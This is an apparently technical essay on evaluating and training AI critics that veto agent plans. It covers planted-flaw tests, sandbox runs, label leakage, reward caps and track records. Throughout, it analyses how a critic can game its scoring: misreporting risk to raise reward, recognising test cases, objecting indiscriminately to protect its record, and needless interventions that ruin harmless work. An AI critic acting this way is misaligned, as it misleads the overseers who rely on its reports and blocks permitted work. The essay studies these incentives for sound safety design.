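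Unrealistic tests can make screeners look better than they are. The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners may learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. They still think the system serves its purpose, because about two thirds of the images looked realistic.

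In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other critiques of the same code could then be judged partly on whether they identified the planted bug.

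CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these bugs differ considerably from language models' mistakes. The natural errors weren't a fair sample either, because a person had already caught each one, so neither set represents errors that nobody had noticed.

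To look for errors that people miss, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The critic therefore seems to find real errors that people miss, although reading the critique first may have swayed some contractors.

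Planted flaws were still useful for training. Critics trained without them did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, probably because contractors agreed less often about critiques when they had no known bug to check against.

A critic that can recognize the test plans needs to be honest only about those to score well. The same problem arises with plans that are safe enough to run. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, but performance improved smoothly with size, so a larger critic may easily recognize a test that a smaller one can't.

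### Sound plans and false alarms

If every test plan has a flaw, a critic can get a perfect score by always objecting. The airport hit rate has the same weakness when used alone, but staff can open a suspicious bag and find out whether the screener was right. A gatekeeper often can't check a plan this way, so it needs to include test plans that it knows are sound.

Finding sound examples is harder than it seems. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle text and images notice errors in the questions they receive. Its main set contains only faulty questions, so it includes a second set of valid ones to measure false alarms. Some questions that the original sources treated as correct turned out to be ambiguous or contradictory, so the valid set includes only questions that passed two independent checks. Models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms.

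*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains a model to criticize its own mathematical reasoning, scores criticism by the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct work and accuracy on faulty work. The harmonic mean is low if either figure is low. A critic that always objects gets 100% on faulty work and 0% on correct work, so it scores 0. A critic that gets 90% on one and 50% on the other scores about 64%. This measure penalizes critics that object indiscriminately, but it treats reports as yes or no, so it can't show whether a critic should have reported 0.3 instead of 0.6.

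A critic can also object for the wrong reason. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tests whether models can detect mistakes in calls to software tools and name their type. Claude 3.5, an older model, scored about 82 out of 100 for detecting mistakes made by models but only 56 for naming their type, a difference that a gatekeeper counting only objections would have missed.

Pre-Ex-Bench, a 2025 benchmark described in *TRACE* (2026), most closely matches a gatekeeper's needs. Its software writes a harmless plan for an AI agent, inserts a known type of risk at a chosen level of difficulty, and uses an automated filter to remove poor examples. This produces safe and risky plans with labels that don't depend on running them. *OSGuard* likewise uses labelled actions to test the guardrail it uses on live tasks, so the guardrail can get credit for an action it blocks.

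The proportion of flawed plans in the test set also matters. Suppose a warning sign, such as a missing backup step, appears in 80% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. If half the test plans are flawed, a plan with this sign has a 0.8 chance of being flawed, so the critic scores best by reporting 0.8. If only 5% of real plans are flawed, the chance is about 0.17, and the gatekeeper should run the plan. A critic trained on the test plans could therefore raise many false alarms in real use, even if every planted flaw is realistic. The gatekeeper can avoid this by testing with a realistic mix, though it may then need thousands of sound plans to include a few hundred flawed ones. It could also adjust the critic's reports if it knows how common real flaws are.

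### Simulated runs

A planted flaw tests the critic on a different plan from the one it blocked. To test the blocked plan itself, the gatekeeper could run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where the plan can't hurt anyone. If every plan goes through the sandbox, the critic can't avoid a score by objecting.

The critic would then be forecasting the sandbox result. Suppose the sandbox reproduces 80% of real harms and also shows harm for 5% of harmless plans. A plan with a 0.6 chance of doing real harm has a 0.5 chance of failing there, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. The gatekeeper can convert the forecast back into a probability of real harm if it knows both rates. But to measure them, it needs plans that have run both in the sandbox and for real, and the critic will have cleared most of these. The sandbox may be worse at reproducing the failures of flagged plans.

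Some harms will never appear in a test copy. A copy of the payment software with invented customers has no real card numbers to leak and no criminals trying to steal them. A critic scored only on sandbox results has no incentive to warn about such a leak, just as it had none to mention a fault the scanner couldn't detect.

Replacing the sandbox with a learned model makes the check easier to run but adds the model's own errors. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that uses a "world model" to predict what their actions will lead to. The paper tests the guardrail against recorded sequences of actions, not against the world model's predictions. A language model marked the hazards in these recordings, and two people reviewed the marks. One measure credits the guardrail only if it steps in before the first hazardous action. Any test of a critic would benefit from such a measure,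 because a correct objection is little use once the database is gone. If the gatekeeper scored a critic against the critic's own world model, the score would miss every error in that model and the critic would look perfect.

### Later review by experts

An expert can also review an objection after the gatekeeper has blocked the plan. *AgentGuard* (2026), which adds guardrails to a coding agent, had reviewers classify the guardrails' effects this way. The reviewers found that the guardrails made the agent safer in 129 cases and did damage in 32. The agent still completed all its harmless work in 100 of the 129. Across all the runs, the reviewers counted 55 that lost some harmless work because of an intervention, which a log of blocked actions doesn't show. These labels are expert opinions, though, and can be wrong.

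Reviewing is easier if the critic must supply evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) concerns questions too hard for people to mark unaided, and it requires a critic to provide a "witness" with each objection, such as a failing test, a counterexample or a contradiction in the answer. The objection counts only if a verifier with a fixed budget upholds it. For the payment software, a critic could point to the two lines that each charge the customer, and an engineer could confirm the fault without running anything.

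This method rewards critics for flaws that are easy to demonstrate. A critic may have good reason to put a plan's risk at 0.3 because similar plans have often failed, yet be unable to point to a particular error. If the gatekeeper rewards only objections with a witness, the critic gains nothing by reporting that risk. Even when the method shows that a flaw exists, it doesn't show how likely the flaw is to do harm.

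### Keeping the critic away from its own label

Reviewers who read the critic's report before judging a plan may simply agree with the critic. A persuasive critic could then raise its score by arguing well for a false warning. Della Penna's remedy, "settlement factorization", allows the report to influence the decision about the plan. Once that decision is fixed, the report must have no further influence on the label that determines the critic's score.

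The gatekeeper could use the critic's full report to decide whether to block a plan, then send the plan to a specialist who never sees the report. It would settle in advance how to choose the specialist and what instructions to give, so that the critic can't influence either.

This separation is rarely perfect. The specialist may hear about the critic's argument from a colleague, or an AI reviewer may have learned from the critic's earlier reports. Della Penna therefore compares the label the gatekeeper actually uses with a reference label that the report can't influence. The leakage, ε, is the largest possible difference between their probabilities. If the reference process would call a plan harmful 30% of the time and the actual one does so 33% of the time, the leakage for that plan is 0.03. The label sensitivity, L, limits how much the critic's pay can depend on the label, and is 1 for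 a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1. Della Penna proves that leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty over a given lie by at most

2 × L × ε.

Suppose the critic believes there is a 0.3 probability that an independent specialist would call a plan harmful, but it considers reporting 0.6. With a clean label, the honest report scores better on average by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09 points. If the leakage is 0.03, the critic can lose at most 0.06 of that advantage, so honesty still scores better by at least 0.03. If the leakage is 0.05, the possible loss is 0.10, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to score better.

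Smaller lies are harder to rule out. An honest report scores only 0.01 more than a report of 0.2, so the leakage would have to be below 0.005 to guarantee that the critic won't report 0.2 instead. At a leakage of 0.03, the bound rules out only lies that differ from the critic's true estimate by more than about 0.24.

The bound includes a factor of two because leakage can both lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying. Suppose the gatekeeper awards 1 point if the critic's yes-or-no verdict matches the label, and an unbiased specialist would call the plan harmful half the time. If the actual reviewer does so 53% of the time, the critic's expected score is 0.53 for saying "harmful" and 0.47 for saying "harmless". The critic gains 0.06 by following the reviewer's bias, which is exactly 2 × 1 × 0.03. No smaller bound would cover this case, though the gain is often smaller under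 quadratic scoring.

Higher pay doesn't fix a leaky label, because it increases the possible loss as well as the advantage of honesty. At a leakage of 0.05, multiplying the critic's pay by ten raises the advantage from 0.09 to 0.9 and the possible loss from 0.10 to 1.0. Higher pay can, however, outweigh a critic's interest in the decision itself. Suppose a false warning would bring a consultant follow-up work worth 0.05 points. At a leakage of 0.03, the guaranteed advantage of honesty is only 0.03, which is too small to keep her honest. Doubling her pay raises it to 0.06, which is enough.

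Random audits reduce the leakage. If the gatekeeper uses the clean reference label for a share a of the plans, the leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. If ε is 0.1, the gatekeeper must audit more than 55% of plans to protect the 0.09 advantage. These audits can be expensive, but they don't require running a harmful plan. The critic's report must not affect the chance of an audit, or the critic will lie where audits are unlikely.

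A gatekeeper can look for leakage by giving reviewers the same plans and evidence with different versions of the critic's report. If they call 52% of the plans harmful with one version and 47% with another, the report is influencing the label. This test can show that leakage exists, but a clean result doesn't prove that the leakage is small. Della Penna says a reliable upper limit on leakage has to come from the design of the review process, which could, for example, add carefully measured noise so that no single report can change a label's probability by much.

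Even with no leakage, the critic can have a reason to lie if the label depends on the decision. Suppose the gatekeeper labels a plan by its real outcome if it runs and by a specialist's verdict if it is blocked. The specialist never sees the critic's report but knows which plans were blocked, and calls 95% of those harmful. A critic that believes a plan has a 0.1 chance of doing harm expects a score of 0.91 if it reports 0.1. If it reports 0.95, the gatekeeper blocks the plan and the critic expects about 0.95. Settlement factorization allows this, because the report affects the label only through the decision. To remove the incentive to lie, the gatekeeper would have to send cleared plans to the specialist as well, hide which ones it blocked, and always score the critic on the specialist's verdict.

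## Do these results hold for AI critics trained by reward?

The theorems about honest scoring describe an expert that works out which report earns the highest score on average and submits it. In training by reward, a neural network instead generates a report with some randomness and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring reports more likely.

The theorems assume an expert that is indifferent to risk, cares only about the score for its current report, knows how the gatekeeper decides, and has no stake in the decision. Training can produce a critic that meets or violates each of these assumptions.

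### Four assumptions about the critic

Standard training methods push towards a higher average reward, so a 2% chance of 38 points counts the same as a certain 0.76. The assumption that critics are indifferent to risk therefore holds almost automatically, but developers can break it by limiting the size of rewards.

The second assumption fails when training credits a report with rewards that arrive later. Suppose an agent revises and resubmits any plan that the critic blocks, and the gatekeeper runs 2% of flagged plans and weights their scores by 50. The critic believes a plan has a 0.1 chance of doing harm. An honest report earns 0.91 on average and ends the task. A report just above 0.2 flags the plan and earns 0.90, but it usually brings a second plan to review, worth perhaps another 0.91. If the first report gets credit for both scores, the critic learns to overstate the risk. If scores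 are recorded as penalties, it learns to understate the risk instead. For a plan with a 0.3 chance of harm, an honest objection brings an average penalty of 0.21, and reviewing the revision adds another 0.09, while reporting 0.2 brings a penalty of 0.22 and ends the task. Crediting each report only with its own score fixes both problems.

A trained critic doesn't need to know the decision rule, because it learns from the results. But early results can mislead it. If none of its first 100 flagged plans run, every objection has scored 0, while even a bad plan that it let through has scored above 0. The critic may then stop objecting, which leaves no flagged plans that could run and correct the habit. Subtracting 0.84 from every score before weighting helps, because letting through a plan with a risk of 0.6 then scores -0.24 on average.

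Training can also give the critic a stake in the decision. If a company trains the critic and the agent as one system, it might add 0.1 to the critic's reward whenever a task finishes without harm. The critic then gets more reward by reporting 0.2 than by reporting the true risk for any plan with a risk between 0.2 and about 0.43. Hudson raises a related danger for critics whose forecasts are used as an agent's training reward. Only one action can run in each round, so developers would have to judge the others by the critic's predictions. A critic that gains from predictable outcomes would then train the agent to propose predictable actions instead of good ones.

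A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain that conditioning on the action solves this only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone. They prove that without this condition, some systems with the same causal structure have no correct conditional forecast. A critic that explains its objections can easily break the condition, because the agent may add a check for the fault the critic describes.

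Boeken and colleagues also distinguish whether a payment produces correct forecasts from whether it aligns the forecaster's interests with the decision maker's, two questions that earlier work had merged. Rewarding accuracy addresses only the first, so developers have to check separately whether a critic has a stake in the decision.

### When rewards have a ceiling

Developers often limit the size of any single reward, because one very large value can undo many earlier adjustments. Suppose they cap the multiplier of 50 at 10 and still run 2% of flagged plans. A critic that believes the risk is 0.6 now expects a reward of 0.02 × 10 × 0.76 = 0.152 for an honest warning. If it reports a risk of 0.2, the plan runs and it expects 0.60. So it understates the risk, as it does for every other plan it should flag. Even when it is certain of harm, it expects a reward of 0.2 for saying so and 0.36 for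 reporting a risk of 0.2.

| Reward for a critic that believes the risk is 0.6 | Honest report | Report of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier of 50** | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| **Multiplier capped at 10** | 0.152 | 0.60 |
| **Multiplier of 50, then every reward divided by 5** | 0.152 | 0.12 |
| **0.84 subtracted first, multiplier capped at 10** | −0.016 | −0.24 |

Dividing every reward by five keeps the largest one at 10 and leaves honesty the better choice. But under the simplest training methods, each adjustment is then a fifth as large, so learning takes about five times as long. Developers could take larger steps, but that brings back the jumps that the limit was meant to prevent. Smaller rewards also have less influence relative to anything that developers haven't scaled down. For example, many training methods penalize a model for drifting from its starting behaviour. If learning to give this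 warning adds 0.05 in such penalties, honesty's gain of 0.16 at full scale outweighs them, but its gain of 0.032 at one-fifth scale does not.

Subtracting 0.84 first works with a capped multiplier because the cap then shrinks rewards and penalties for flagged plans by the same factor. It does not work if the software clips the final reward instead. Suppose it clips rewards to between −10 and 10. An honest report of 0.6 averages −4 when the plan runs. A report of 1 earns 8 if harm occurs and, because of the clip, loses only 10 instead of 42 if it doesn't. It therefore averages 0.8, so the critic learns to claim certainty.

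The gatekeeper could avoid these problems by running 10% of flagged plans, which needs a multiplier of only 10. If 60% of 1,000 flagged plans are harmful, this raises the expected cost of testing from $400,000 to $2 million.

Training code commonly subtracts an average score, called a baseline, from each reward to reduce noise, and this can bring the original problem back. The subtraction is harmless if blocked plans stay in the data with a score of 0, because the code then subtracts the baseline from them too. If the code instead discards them as missing, it subtracts the baseline from a cleared plan every time but from a flagged plan only in the 2% of cases when it runs. With a baseline of 0.8, a critic then gains 0.11 on average for honestly reporting a risk of 0.1 and about 0.88 for a false objection.

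### What simulated agents learned

Wang and Pfeiffer's 2022 simulations included a rule that rewards lying as well as one that rewards honesty. A decision maker chose between two urns and wanted one with mostly red balls. Simple software agents each saw one ball, reported a probability for each urn, and earned a score for improving on the previous forecast.

Under the random rule, the decision maker picked the favourite 90% of the time and the other urn 10%, and divided each score by the probability of that pick. The agents learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities. Groups of three to fifteen agents with one ball each did as well as a single agent that saw all the balls. The drawback was that one pick in ten went to the urn that looked worse.

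Under the fixed rule, the decision maker always picked the urn that the forecasts favoured, and forecasts for the other urn were not scored. A lone agent usually learned to be honest, even though lying would have earned more reward. But in some runs, an agent that had drawn a red ball from one urn learned to understate the other urn's chances, so that the decision maker would pick the urn the agent knew something about.

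No agent learned the equivalent lie after drawing a blue ball. A blue ball makes an urn look worse, so getting the decision maker to pick that urn takes a much bigger lie about the other urn. A lie that is too small leaves the decision unchanged and lowers the agent's score. The agents learned by small improvements, and they never moved from small lies, which lost points, to the large ones that would have raised their scores.

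A critic whose blocked plans go unscored can more easily learn the lie that raises its score. If it believes the risk is 0.6, every report above 0.2 earns 0 and a report of 0.2 earns 0.60. Smaller lies don't change its score, and if its reports vary enough, it will report 0.2 by accident. For a plan with a risk of 0.25, a slight variation is enough. Understatement would therefore probably start with plans just above the limit. The urn simulations don't show whether it would spread from there to dangerous plans.

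Wang and Pfeiffer also had three agents report in turn under the fixed rule. The first learned to overstate both urns' chances and earned most of the reward. The other two then corrected the overstatement, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. Each agent had only twelve adjustable numbers, so a lone agent's failure to find a profitable lie is weak evidence of what a large model would find.

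### Two studies of critics that did damage

A critic can also make things worse for reasons other than incentives. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies critics in automated machine learning, where software searches for the combination of model type, data preparation and settings that predicts best. In each of eight rounds, a language model read the results so far, commented on them and chose which of 96 combinations to try next. The software kept the best one found. Du and colleagues compared this with picking combinations at random.

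They had tested all 96 combinations in advance, so unlike most gatekeepers, they knew the quality of the ones the critic passed over.

When the critic was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the search did worse than random picking on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 in AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On the worst dataset, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Good advice could raise AUC by only about 0.005, because random picking already found nearly the best combination.

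Stronger critics usually did less harm, but a larger model was not always a better critic. A 14-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.012 of random picking on all six datasets where Du and colleagues tried it, while a 70-billion-parameter model did worse than random picking on five of the six. The original critic's losses also nearly disappeared when the search ran longer and covered more combinations.

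The direction of the errors mattered more than their number. When Du and colleagues replaced good choices with random ones, performance fell by less than 0.005, even when they replaced all of them. Deliberately bad choices eventually did real damage, though on most datasets the search tolerated them in 60% or more of the rounds. Random errors do little harm here because the search keeps its best result and can ignore a bad pick. A gatekeeper lacks this protection because a harmful plan does damage as soon as it runs.

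| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| **Have the critic reason step by step** | Cut the loss on the worst dataset from 0.278 to 0.041, but three of four datasets stayed below random picking |
| **Combine five sampled answers** | Did worse than step-by-step reasoning alone |
| **Pick at random after a choice that brings no improvement** | Moved the average on six datasets from 0.0054 below random picking to 0.0005 above |
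| **Train a detector for bad advice** | Brought the average to 0.0002 below random picking |

The simple rule in the third row did best on average, though it didn't protect every dataset. It needs a result after every choice, but a blocked plan doesn't produce one. The detector distinguished harmful from harmless advice very well in tests, with an AUC of 0.98, but gave no better results than the simple rule. A single call to the language model produced both the criticism and the next choice, so the damage can't be attributed to the criticism alone, a limitation that isn't clear from the study's title.

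*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that even an accurate critic can do damage. The critic in the study watched AI agents work and predicted whether they would fail. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or kept the step and added a warning.

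On a set of questions that require combining several documents, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost nothing under the best setting. The same critic rescued some runs that would have failed and ruined others that would have succeeded, and the agents differed greatly in how they took the interruption. Vasudev and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

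f × r − (1 − f) × d.

Here f is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r is the share of those failures that it rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. They recommend measuring all three on about 50 tasks first. In their trial on simulated household chores, f was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56, which predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The estimate of d can only be rough, because only about five in 50 tasks succeed without the critic.

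Neither study trained a critic by reward while it could veto plans, so neither tests the theory of incentives. Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic on recorded runs with known results, which it could not stop. A critic trained that way has no blocked plans to exploit, at least until its developers retrain it on runs it interrupted.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor without creating this incentive. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and its training target would be the probability that a careful reasoner would assign given that data and some initial assumptions. No part of training may reward or select a predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answers. As in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a guardrail withholds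 any output whose estimated risk is too high. Any consequences observed later can be added to a future predictor's dataset as ordinary observations, but they don't affect the current predictor.

If a critic with a veto is scored only on data that existed before it answered, it can't raise its score by blocking a plan. This removes the reward for misreporting within a training run.

The motive could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors do so. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of such predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. How reassuring this bound is depends on those two numbers, which they argue are small but don't measure.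 They also describe requirements for such a system but don't build one.

The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards, and its safety guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the guardrail blocks every plan of a certain type, later datasets will contain no outcomes for that type, so even an honest overestimate of its risk will go uncorrected.

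Random runs would supply those outcomes, and under this proposal they wouldn't need large multipliers to keep the critic honest. But Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions of a predictor by how wrong their deployed answers turned out to be, since that again selects for consequences. On this view, a gatekeeper can still use a track record to decide how far to trust a predictor.

### Keeping three counts

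If a critic has reviewed 5,000 plans, a useful track record separates them into three groups: plans it approved, plans it flagged that ran in the random draw, and plans it flagged that never ran.

| | Plans | Average reported risk | Did harm | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 4,000 | 0.05 | 200 | 4% to 6% |
| **Flagged, ran in the draw** | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
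| **Flagged, never ran** | 980 | 0.60 | Unknown | About the same as the row above |

The last row can use a range estimated from other plans only because the draw was random. That range suggests that between 350 and 790 of the 980 blocked plans would have done harm. Plans too dangerous to enter the draw need a separate row, without a range estimated from other plans.

No single figure summarizes these results well, because it would depend on whether the 980 objections count as correct warnings or false alarms. Counting them as correct warnings makes 99.2% of the critic's objections right, but a critic that objected at random would do about as well. Counting them as false alarms makes 1.2% right, but even a perfect critic could get no more than 2%.

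Leaving out the plans that never ran looks more reasonable, and the error is harder to catch. Of the 4,020 plans that ran, the critic was right about 3,812 (3,800 harmless approvals and 12 harmful flagged plans), or 94.8%. A much worse critic, with the same approvals but whose flagged plans are harmful only 10% of the time, would have two harmful plans among its 20 test runs and score 94.6%. The scores are so close because flagged plans make up a fifth of the plans each critic reviewed but only about one in 200 of the plans counted. If each test run instead counts as 50 flagged plans, as it should, the first critic scores 88% and the second 78%.

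Even those figures treat every harmless flagged plan as a mistake. If a critic correctly reports a risk of 0.6 for each of 20 plans, about eight will be harmless, but a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.2 is still right to block them all. Comparing the average reported risk with the rate of harm is fairer, so the table gives both. Twenty runs are too few to make this comparison separately for reports of 0.3 and 0.9.

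### Critics with a clean record to protect

The assumption that a critic cares only about its current score fails when the critic has a lasting reputation. Suppose a human adviser receives the usual fixed fee for blocked plans and loses her contract the first time a plan she approved does harm. For a plan with a risk of 0.05, an honest approval earns her about 0.11 points more than an objection, but it also carries a 5% chance of losing the contract. If the contract is worth more than about 2.25 points to her, she does better by objecting.

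The same thing can happen with an AI critic that doesn't care about its future. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a critic on 100 plans each, every plan has a 0.05 chance of doing harm, and the developer keeps only versions that never approved a harmful plan. Nine versions correctly approve every plan, and the tenth objects to every plan. Each of the nine has a 0.6% chance of approving no harmful plans, so there is about a 95% chance that the developer keeps only the tenth.

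In tasks with many steps, a critic can protect its record by objecting early. If each of ten steps has a 0.02 chance of doing harm, a critic that lets the agent finish faces an 18% chance of harm on its record, while one that stops the agent at the first step faces almost none. A test that gives credit for any objection before the first dangerous step also rewards early objections. The record should therefore show when the critic made each objection, and the gatekeeper should let a few randomly chosen interrupted tasks continue to see how they end. Vasudev and colleagues allowed their critic at most three interventions per task, which limits the damage from needless objections but doesn't show which ones were needless.

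### After an update

A critic's track record applies only to the version that was scored. Llama-3.1-8B's worst result in the tests by Du and colleagues was on a dataset where a model of about the same size, released a year later by another developer, did slightly better than random picking. A new version of a critic could be better or worse than the old one by just as much, even if it keeps the same name.

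The gatekeeper can give the new version the stored plans and compare its reports with the recorded outcomes, as long as the developer didn't train the new version on them. As in D'Amour's lending example, this works well only where the new version is stricter. If the new version clears 100 plans that the old one flagged, only about two of them will have been selected to run by the 2% draw, far too few to show whether clearing such plans is safe.

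Updating the agent that proposes the plans can also make the record out of date, because the same critic can affect two agents very differently, as Vasudev and colleagues found. The gatekeeper should start a new count when either the critic or the agent changes, and it can run flagged plans more often at first. At a run probability of 10%, it gets 20 outcomes from the first 200 flagged plans, whereas at 2% it would need 1,000. The 20 runs do no more harm at the higher rate.
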